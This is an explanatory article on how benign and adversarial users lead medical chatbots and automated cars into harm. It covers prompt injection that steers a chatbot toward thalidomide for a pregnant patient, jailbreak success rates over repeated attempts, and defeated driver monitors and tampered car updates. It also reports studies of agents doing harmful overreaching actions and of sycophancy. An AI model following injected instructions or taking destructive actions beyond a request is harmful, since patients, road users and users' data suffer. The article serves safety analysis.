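# How benign and adversarial users lead safety-critical AI systems into harm, in healthcare and transport

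## What separates benign from adversarial use of a safety-critical AI system?

An AI system is safety-critical if a wrong output or action can injure or kill someone. Examples include chatbots that people consult about symptoms, programs that help clinicians choose a treatment, and software that steers cars. Such a system can fail through its own faults, such as a blinded sensor or a model error, but it can also do harm because of how people behave towards it. A benign user means no harm, whether or not they follow the instructions. An adversarial user deliberately tries to make the system do something that its designers forbid or that harms someone.

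Suppose a man asks a health chatbot about a bad headache and a fever. He also has a stiff neck, but he blames his pillow and doesn't mention it. The chatbot suggests rest and a painkiller. That would be sensible for flu, but it is dangerous here because the three symptoms together can mean meningitis. Clinicians call this under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and here it happens without anyone intending harm.

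The contrasting case comes from an experiment in which a team led by Suh Jun-gyo, a urologist at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, put simulated patients' questions to three chatbot models. In.gr's *Θεαματικά λάθη ιατρικής συμβουλής από πλατφόρμες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) describes a scenario in which a woman ten weeks pregnant asks for help with severe nausea, and malicious software on her phone adds text to her message that she never sees. The added text pushes the model towards thalidomide, a drug known for causing birth defects. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that attacks on pregnant patients succeeded against all three models. The woman is a benign user, and the adversarial user is the person behind the software, even though that person never opens the chatbot.

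### Harm, error and misuse

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from medical devices. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2019), defines harm in its risk-management standard as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For software that advises or drives, it helps to narrow this to a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances, such as a chatbot having mistaken meningitis for flu, or a car steering itself while its driver reads. For harm to occur, the patient must also follow the chatbot's advice, or the car must meet something its software does not recognise. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a maker can lower risk by making harm less likely or less severe.

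Intended use is the use the maker describes in the specifications and instructions, including who the users are and where they work. Reasonably foreseeable misuse happens when people use the system outside its intended purpose in predictable ways. ISO notes that this misuse may be intentional or unintentional.

A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result neither the user nor the maker intended. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, gives the example of a user who enters a laboratory value in mmol/l where the device expects mg/dl. The user may not have looked properly, or may not have known that the two units differ. An earlier usability standard classified errors by such causes, but people often argued about which category an error belonged in. The current standard has dropped the scheme. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because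 a clearer label helps a user who didn't look properly more than one who doesn't know the units differ.

That current standard, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020), divides normal use into correct use and use error, and treats abnormal use as a separate category. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that no further reasonable design of the user interface could control. IEC's examples are sabotage and reckless use. A slip therefore counts as normal use, however bad its consequences. Medtec China, a trade fair for the device industry, disputes this with the case of a cardiologist who, after twelve hours' work, unintentionally sets a device too high and permanently damages a patient's heart. It argues that this is neither normal use, because it departs from standard practice, nor abnormal use, because it was unintentional. The argument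 looks mistaken, because an unintended setting with an unwanted result is a use error, and IEC counts use errors as normal use so that makers will design against them.

### Intent and purpose

Two questions sort most cases: does the person intend harm, and is the use within the system's intended purpose?

| | Within the intended purpose | Outside the intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **No intent to harm** | Health: a patient describes a headache to a symptom checker and omits his stiff neck. Road: a driver uses motorway assistance on a motorway and looks up too late when the car drifts. | Health: a patient asks a general chatbot, whose maker warns against relying on it for medical advice, whether to double a dose. Road: a driver switches on motorway assistance in a city street full of cyclists. |
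| **Intent to harm** | Health: a carer puts an ordinary question to a drug-interaction checker because she wants to poison a relative. Road: a man books a robotaxi in the usual way to stalk a former partner. | Health: an attacker adds hidden text so that a chatbot recommends a drug that injures a fetus. Road: an attacker takes over a car's controls remotely and crashes it. |

The driver who looks up too late shows over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or leaving the system unsupervised more than its reliability justifies. He has broken no rule about where to use the system. The carer who wants to poison a relative is hard to guard against because she asks the same question a worried daughter would, so a safeguard that checks only inputs will miss her.

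For a general chatbot, asking whether a use fits the system's purpose is a weaker test than asking whether its maker could expect that use. Most such models carry a warning against relying on them for medical advice, yet Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that more than 40 million people take medical questions to ChatGPT every day. Use on that scale may fall outside the stated purpose, but no maker can call it unexpected. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit over such use, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

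Digital Trends' *My friend has cancer. I saw her ask ChatGPT for medical advice* describes a 24-year-old woman in treatment for breast cancer who photographed a painkiller and wanted to ask whether she could take two pills at once. She wrote in Hindi, which is not her first language, and mistranslated her question so that it referred to "both medicines". ChatGPT then brought in a second painkiller from an earlier conversation and warned her against combining the two. The writer judged the advice accurate. The woman took painkillers and became ill some hours later, but this does not establish that the misunderstanding caused her illness. ChatGPT misunderstood her because of one mistranslated word and a detail from an old chat, without any bad intent on her part.

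### Cases on the border

The definitions of benign and adversarial user overlap, because someone can mean no harm and still work hard to make a system do what its designers forbid.

Many cars with driver assistance use a camera or a steering-wheel sensor to check the driver's attention, and issue reminders when it lapses. A driver who finds the reminders tiresome and disables the monitor only wants a quieter journey, so on the grid he belongs with people who mean no harm but stray outside the intended purpose. The medical terms fit him badly when applied to the road. His act is deliberate, so it is not a use error. It is abnormal use only if no further reasonable design could have stopped him, and a better monitor might have. Medtec China is more convincing here, arguing that IEC's categories leave out deliberate violations that a maker could reasonably control. Agarwal, who writes on medical-device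 risk, finds a similar gap, since the usability process covers only the use errors among all foreseeable misuse. An analyst who relies on that process alone will miss this driver. The same behaviour can also stop being abnormal use simply because someone invents a monitor that is harder to fool.

A patient in pain might ask a chatbot for the dose of a strong drug and, when it refuses, misdescribe his situation until it answers. He wants relief, and he may even be asking about a medicine that his doctor prescribed. But he has used the same method a poisoner would, and the text of the request may not distinguish them. It seems right to base the robustness of the safeguard on the method and the form of the refusal on the likely motive. Most people who press for a dose need a pharmacist, and a refusal that directs them to one removes much of their reason to evade it.

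A person in crisis who presents a question about suicide as research for a novel is even harder to place on the grid, because "intent to harm" does not fit someone whose only possible victim is herself. Her disguise defeats the safeguard just as an attacker's would, but it would be perverse to call her adversarial for it, since she is the person the safeguard exists to protect. Real novelists ask such questions too. The chatbot has only the question, and possibly some earlier conversation, to tell them apart, so its designers have to choose a response that is tolerable for the novelist and safe for the person in crisis.

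### Whether to keep accident and malice apart

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) treat safety and malicious uses in separate chapters of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, and trace accidents to instructions that a user specified badly or an assistant misinterpreted. Research on accidents sometimes needs a stricter distinction. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer for a user, and counts a harm as unintended behaviour only if the instruction and everything the agent encounters are wholly benign. Without this rule, nobody could tell whether the harm came from the agent or from an attacker. The paper also excludes slips of execution, so the agent must have pursued a harmful course that its user never wanted.

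By contrast, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, use "misuse case" and "abuse case" as synonyms for any misuse of a system, malicious or accidental, while acknowledging that others define the terms by intent. They group the two kinds of misuse for efficiency. A check that accepts only inputs meeting set criteria will stop a typing error as well as some attacks, so a team that lists both kinds together finds the shared remedy sooner. Teams may still list the two kinds separately, provided they consider both. For each case, they also ask whether someone could attack the AI system that way or use the system to attack someone else. They use "adversary" to include unintended users generally, whereas an adversarial user as defined above must act deliberately.

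A single study may both separate benign from adversarial causes and combine them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares recorded AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. Its detailed scheme separates overreliance and unsafe use from fraud, scams and manipulation, but its broader comparison groups systems that err with systems that come under attack as "system failures". That grouping is defensible because an investor may care little why a product failed, but an engineer needs to know the cause to prevent the next failure.

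### Safety engineering and security engineering

The distinction between benign and adversarial use matters to engineers because a measure that works against accidents may do nothing against an attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish by intent between safety, which concerns unintended harm, and security, which concerns deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m*. To guard against noise on the line, she attaches a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum from the message he receives, *m′*, and if the two don't match, he knows that something has changed. This catches most random corruption, but Eve can alter the message on purpose and attach a matching checksum, CRC(*m′*). To detect such changes, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key *k*, *S* =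 MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve cannot produce without the key.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) observes that the measures developers use to align models with human wishes reduce accidental harm but are not robust enough against attackers. Part of the reason is that attackers search for rare failures. If one phrasing in a million makes a chatbot recommend a lethal dose, ordinary patients will rarely hit on it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The one-in-a-million figure therefore understates the danger from attackers.

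Safety engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system can reach a hazard and for the requirements that prevent it. Security engineers use threat analysis to work out what an attacker could achieve, how feasible it is and what would stop it. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), complains that Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and gives an example of what this may obscure. A company argues that its automated car has a countermeasure for every hazard the company has identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This defeats the safety argument, but reviewers who think only of hazards might never ask how the company verifies its updates. Safety measures can also weaken security, since remote diagnostics and emergency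 maintenance passwords give attackers new ways in.

### How language models take instructions

A language model is a program that has learned from large quantities of text to predict how a text continues. A chatbot built on one combines the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's question, and perhaps a document or web page into a single text, which the model processes as a whole to generate a reply. Markers separate the parts, and the model learns in training to give the developer's instructions more weight, but this tendency can fail. Because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, it can treat a sentence in a patient's record or on a web page as an instruction.

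Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that inspect inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce output these safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often by a third party, that the model treats as instructions. The user is often the victim of a prompt injection, as the pregnant woman was. Users can also mislead a model unintentionally. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and a patient who is sincerely wrong about his illness is enough to trigger it.

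### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a human could. Here, driver assistance means Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed but a human driver must supervise throughout, ready to correct it at once. At Level 3, the system drives itself in limited conditions, but a human must take over when alerted. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system drives without human supervision within set conditions, such as a mapped district of a city, and must bring itself to a safe state if it cannot continue.

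The automation levels describe who has to watch the road and give little indication of how skilfully a car drives. A Level 2 car may go for hours without a mistake, but its driver must still be ready to correct the next one, so the driver's inattention is itself a safety problem. A robotaxi passenger may sleep because she isn't responsible for supervising the car. Those who can still endanger her include pedestrians, other motorists, the company's remote staff and anyone who tries to deceive the car's sensors or break into its software.

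## How does a user's action become harm?

Several events separate a person's reason for using an AI system from any injury, and usually one of them goes well enough to stop the rest. Hoffmann (2025) calls the events between a system's deployment and its harmful outcome the chain of harm in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of recorded incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. When a person uses the system, the chain has six steps: the user's aim and state, the input, the system's output, someone's acceptance of that output, an action in the world, and the injury.

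### From aim to injury

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot at three in the morning how much paracetamol syrup to give her feverish son. Her aim is good, but she is tired and frightened, and people in that state leave out details. An attacker has a different aim and is usually in a different state, because he can choose when to act and take his time. He can also change a victim's state, for instance by sending a false warning that makes them hurry.

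The syrup comes in two strengths, and the mother doesn't mention that she has the stronger one, so her input is incomplete. A single slip can also make an input wrong. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a US Navy unmanned vessel that reportedly capsized its support boat in 2025 after receiving an inadvertent command, endangering anyone aboard. An adversarial user can write a jailbreak or, as with the simulated pregnant patients, plant a prompt injection in someone else's input. A car's input includes whatever its cameras capture, so a stranger on the pavement can supply some of it.

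The chatbot calculates the dose for the weaker syrup. Its arithmetic is correct, but the answer is about twice what the boy should have. A system can also give a wrong answer even when the user's question is complete. In an attack, the output fails because a safeguard fails. A refusal can also cause harm, because a mother who gets no answer may guess the dose.

She could still catch the mistake by reading the label, but an answer precise to half a millilitre looks as if someone has already checked it. Professionals may have other reasons to accept an output. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. But many states require prescribers to consult the tool, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences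 rely heavily on the scores, and patients in chronic pain, who never used the system, struggle to get their medicine.

When an attacker asks on his own behalf, nobody stops a harmful output from being used, because the only person who could reject it wants it. If he is targeting someone else, the victim or her doctor still has to believe the output, so a plausible wrong dose is more useful to him than an absurd one. In a car with driver assistance, the driver accepts the system's actions by not intervening, while a robotaxi has no driver on board to check what the system does.

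The user then acts. The mother fills a syringe, and she may misread that as well. An attacker needs the drug itself, or access to the victim or the vehicle, and many attempts presumably end here because the chatbot supplies only text. Prescription rules and locked cupboards work at this step, regardless of what the chatbot has said.

Whether a user's action causes injury depends on the circumstances. One double dose will probably do the boy no harm, but several days of them could damage his liver. A car that drifts into the next lane hurts nobody if the lane is empty, but may kill a cyclist riding there. Benign users meet such circumstances by chance, whereas an attacker can choose the patient or the moment. A benign user tends to hurt herself, someone in her care or, on the road, a bystander. An attacker nearly always hurts other people, except when she bypasses a safeguard to harm herself.

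### Two kinds of arithmetic

For benign users, the chances along the chain multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 user in 20 leaves out something vital, that 1 in 10 of those omissions produces a dangerous answer, that half the people who get such an answer act on it, and that 1 in 25 of those who act come to harm. The chance of a harmful event is then 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/25, or 1 in 10,000. If *p* is that chance, *N* the number of users and *s* the average severity of an event, the expected harm is roughly

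*N* × *p* × *s*.

Halving any one of the four chances halves the total. A chatbot that asked which syrup the mother had would reduce the second.

An attacker doesn't leave the early steps to chance, because he supplies a dangerous input every time. What remains uncertain is whether the safeguard gives way, which happens with chance *q* on each attempt. He fails only if all *k* of his attempts fail, and if the attempts are independent the chance of that is (1 − *q*)^*k*. His chance of succeeding at least once is therefore

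1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

To compare benign and hostile users, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 daily users, of whom 100 are hostile. Each benign user has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*p*) of a harmful event each day, so together they suffer about 100 a day. Each hostile user makes 50 attempts a day, and each attempt has a 2% chance (*q*) of success. The chance that a hostile user succeeds at least once in a day is therefore 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, so about 64 of the 100 do.

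| Change to the system | Harmful events among benign users | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 64 |
| Halve *p* | 50 | 64 |
| Halve *q* | 100 | 40 |
| Allow each user 5 attempts | 100 | 10 |

Halving *q* removes well under half of the successes because many attackers who would have got through more than once in 50 tries still get through once. To bring 64 successes down to 32, the designers would have to cut *q* to about 0.76%. Against attackers with 200 attempts each, halving *q* from 2% to 1% only reduces the successes from 98 to 87. On these numbers, limiting attempts works much better, and it doesn't affect the mother, who asks only once or twice. But it works only as long as an attacker can't open another account.

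The two columns count different things. A harmful event among benign users is an injury, while a successful attack is an output that the safeguards should have stopped, which may harm no one. Severity weights can correct for this. If the average benign event scores 1 and the average successful attack scores 5, attacks account for 320 units of harm and benign use for 100. But suppose nine in ten successful attacks cause no harm, because the attacker was only curious or had no means to act, and the tenth still scores 5. The average is then 0.5, attacks account for 32 units, and accidents are the larger problem again. One attacker who corrupted a web page that thousands of patients' chatbots read could cause more harm than either total.

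Severity is hard to judge. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the example above, the ranking changes once a successful attack is about 1.6 times as severe as an accident, and ratings this inconsistent could hardly establish a difference of that size.

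### When attempts are not independent

The attacker's formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability *q*, but measurements on real models don't fit this assumption. Most of these measurements concern prompt injection against agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), so they can't be used to estimate *q* for a medical chatbot. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%.

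The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so *q* depends on the setting as well as the model.

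The shortfall arises because an attacker's attempts resemble one another, so repeating a hopeless approach gains little. In the invented example, suppose half the attackers try something the chatbot never gets wrong, while the other half succeed on 4% of their attempts. The average *q* is still 2%, but about 44 attackers get through instead of 64.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from refusals, which raises *q* as they go on, and they talk to each other. If one of the hundred finds a method that works reliably and publishes it, the other 99 may need only one attempt each. The formula is most useful for showing how repeated attempts increase the risk, and its output is only a rough guide.

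Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, even against good models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, a success rate per attempt (*q*) of only 7% would be enough. Newer models have improved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even against Opus 5, an attack was ten times as likely to succeed within fifteen attempts as in one. On the same benchmark, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within fifteen attempts.

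The benign formula is more robust because it doesn't require injuries to be independent. If a faulty update gives a thousand people the same wrong dose on the same day, their injuries are linked, but the long-run average is still *N* × *p* × *s*. However, *p* is hard to measure because accurately estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of tests.

### Accident and malice in the incident records

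Without good values for *p* and *q*, one might count past harm instead. The largest public source is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of news reports about harm and near misses. Its automatically generated labels classify 560 incidents (57%) as unintentional and 416 (42%) as intentional, with 12 in neither category.

Hoffmann analysed a random sample of 200 incidents from the database and also found more accidental than intentional harm. Hoffmann sorts the causes into six mechanisms. The three intentional ones are systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because someone has put it in the wrong setting. AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias, contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48,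 someone had either misused a system or built one to do harm, but Hoffmann could not tell which. Some incidents involved more than one mechanism.

Neither set of figures measures the balance between benign and adversarial users of safety-critical systems. The database labels harm intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, so the label includes cases where a company programs a system to deceive its customers. Of the 283 incidents filed under malicious actors and misuse, 193 concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 84 concern disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns, so very few can involve someone trying to injure a patient or crash a car. Hoffmann adds that most of the database's attacks on AI systems took place in experiments and hurt nobody.

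Hoffmann also treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and classifies borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. This convention is reasonable, but it increases the number of cases counted as accidents.

The larger problem is that which incidents reach the database depends on journalists, and Hoffmann notes that they favour events that grab attention or fit current debates. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that accounts of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Between May and July 2026 the editors added 148 incidents, 18 of them involving robotaxis, surgical navigation and other systems that act in the physical world, but Atherton warns that such clusters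 also partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

For medical advice, this bias probably hides accidents more than malice. A faked video of a politician makes the news, but a child's overdose goes into a hospital file that may never mention a chatbot. A robotaxi that hits someone in a city street, by contrast, has witnesses. Covert attacks on medical advice would also be hard to detect, since a patient would have no reason to suspect that someone had altered their question. We also can't calculate *p* from the number of incidents, because nobody knows how many uses there were in total.

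Accidents and attacks are especially hard to tell apart when agents are involved. In its roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) classed seven cases as ordinary failures of agents and software workflows and five as adversarial or unauthorised use, but noted that the groups overlap.

### Severe harm from harmless requests

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* studied how agents cause harm without an attacker. It started from 66 everyday tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of agents that operate a computer. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and a small change of wording that would make it more likely. Three other models voted on whether the harm was plausible and the request still realistic and innocent, which left 361 altered requests.

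An agent then carried out each request while another model checked the run for harm. If the agent did nothing harmful, the program reworded the request and tried again, up to ten times. To make sure that the new wording had caused the harm, the researchers ran the original tasks five times with each of two agents, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's Operator. For these agents, they reported only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in any run.

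In one case, a user wanted to email students who hadn't paid their tuition and asked the agent to include supporting finance documents. The agent attached a record of every student's payment status. In another, a user asked the agent to clean up untracked files in a software project, and the agent deleted the whole project.

| Agent | Requests that led to harm, operating-system tasks | Requests that led to harm, tasks across several applications |
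|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (random sample of 120 requests) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The checking model rated the harm as high or critical for about 10% of requests to Haiku and 15% of those to Opus. Three researchers reviewed a selection of the runs flagged as harmful and confirmed 79.5%, so the rates in the table are probably somewhat too high. Other agents also caused harm. The team gave 117 confirmed requests to seven other agents, three times each, and 35% to 54% of the requests caused harm at least once, depending on the agent.

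The 72.5% success rate comes from a program that kept rewording a request until one version led to harm, so it behaves more like an attacker's 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* than like *p*, the chance that an ordinary request goes wrong, even though every sentence the program tried was innocent. Between 69% and 86% of the harmful results needed at least one rewording. The experiment shows that some innocent wordings are dangerous and that a program can find them with little effort, but it does not measure how often real users write them.

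None of the tasks involved a patient or a vehicle, and the damage was to data, privacy and computer systems. Harm may arise the same way in medicine, when an agent responds to a vague instruction with a sweeping action. A clinic's agent told to tidy up duplicate entries in a medication list could delete a drug that the patient still takes. The rate of harm could be much lower if the clinic's software required a nurse to confirm each deletion, or higher if nobody checked the list before the next prescription. The parallel with driving is weaker, because a robotaxi passenger who enters only a destination gives the system far less to misinterpret.

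## Why do people get poor medical guidance from chatbots that know the answer?

The mother who asked about paracetamol left out the strength of the syrup, but she could still have caught the wrong dose by reading the label. A consultation can fail when someone describes a case or when they decide what to do with the reply, even if the chatbot would have answered a full description correctly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure in a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs) at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

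### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people falling ill in everyday life, with causes ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the right course of action, using a five-step scale from self-care at home, through two levels of primary care, to the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered, as a patient would.

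The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person handled up to two scenarios, and the researchers continued until every group had given 600 answers. Each answer gave a course of action and the conditions that had led the participant to choose it. The conditions were scored as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

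The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using any of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in the course of action they chose. The trial therefore provides no evidence that chatbots led people to choose worse care than a web search would have, only that people did not benefit from using a tool with far more medical knowledge than they had.

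The drop from 95% to 34% in identifying the illness has had most of the attention, but the second column, on choosing the right level of care, matters more for safety, because a patient who goes to hospital in time does not need to have named her illness. Accuracy had less room to fall there, since even with the whole case the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. They were much better at identifying what was wrong than at judging how urgent it was. All four groups of participants, including the control group, tended to underestimate the urgency.

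### Where the right answer went missing

The researchers searched every conversation for the names of conditions to find where right answers were lost. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, or about 69% on average. Roughly a quarter of the right answers were therefore lost before participants had to decide whether to believe them. About half of the rest did not appear in the participant's final answer. Multiplying the rates at each stage gives 0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50, or about 0.34. This breakdown is approximate because participants could also name a relevant condition that the chatbot had never mentioned.

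The team then read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine did not. Doctors expect incomplete accounts and interview their patients, who often can't tell which symptoms are important. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper on "the preformulation gap", points out that most tests of medical models skip this stage, because they start after somebody has turned a vague complaint into a tidy case.

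Adding the missing symptom later may not correct the chatbot's guidance. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models keep relying on the first complaint in a triage conversation and make poor use of later information. Its conversations were simulated or came from clinicians because the researchers had no access to real ones. In two of the Oxford transcripts, by contrast, the chatbot began with correct suggestions and added incorrect ones after the user supplied more detail.

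Users caused only part of the first loss. In two conversations the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. Another chatbot gave a user in the UK a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In the worst inconsistency, two people sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the replies and quotes Bean as saying, "Very, very small words make very big differences." GPT-4o told one user that he might have a migraine and should rest in a dark, quiet room. The other had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told her to go to the emergency room.

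The second loss occurs between the chatbot's correct suggestion and the user's decision. The chatbots proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone who picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. A list of possibilities is useful to a doctor because she knows how to rule some of them out, which is the part of the job a layperson is least able to do. Two participants appear to have judged the suggestions by treating the chatbot as a person, and one of them said it had "seemed pretty confident". Several asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which narrowed what the model could suggest. But some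 users noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

An earlier German trial supports the idea that good input isn't enough. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people judged how urgent a case was, then saw advice and could change their minds. Participants didn't type anything themselves, because the researchers had already entered the full case, in a real patient's words, into either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks structured questions about symptoms. Accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT's advice (54.8% before, 54.2% after) but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's. The trial can't show whether Ada gave better advice or presented it better. In separate interviews, though, people who had used one of the two systems complained of generic replies and more information than they could handle. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test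 of chatbots that advise patients, describes a similar reply that mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Each part may be sound, but the patient still has to guess which one applies to her.

### Exams and simulated patients

Developers often cite exam results to support claims about medical chatbots, so Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores would have predicted the trial's results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well users did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

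Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people would do. The researchers replaced each participant with a language model instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. They also varied far less than people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Scenarios where they struggled to choose the right action were only slightly more likely to be hard for people, and their success at naming conditions had no relationship to people's. A model playing a patient presumably describes its symptoms clearly and processes the whole reply, so a test that relies on one misses the information that the trial found was lost when people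 described their symptoms and read the replies.

### Would newer models do better?

The trial was published in February 2026, but its conversations took place between August and October 2024, and several generations of models have been released since. An OpenAI spokesperson said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the company had since corrected some of the problems in the version the Oxford team used. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free default model, performs about as well as its frontier models on health questions. OpenAI based that claim on its own evaluations. Independent researchers have also tested recent models, but mostly on written cases. For example, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues,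 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases.

No trial comparable to Oxford's appears to have been published in which members of the public used models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed or closed. Greater medical knowledge alone can't have closed it, because the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full case. The models would also have to ask better questions and give clearer instructions. Access to records might help too. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that American users could connect their medical records and data from Apple Health. These could supply history that patients forget to mention, but patients would still have to describe new symptoms, such as a headache that began suddenly ten minutes ago.

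### The ChatGPT Health test

Many people consult a chatbot to find out whether they need a doctor. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later.

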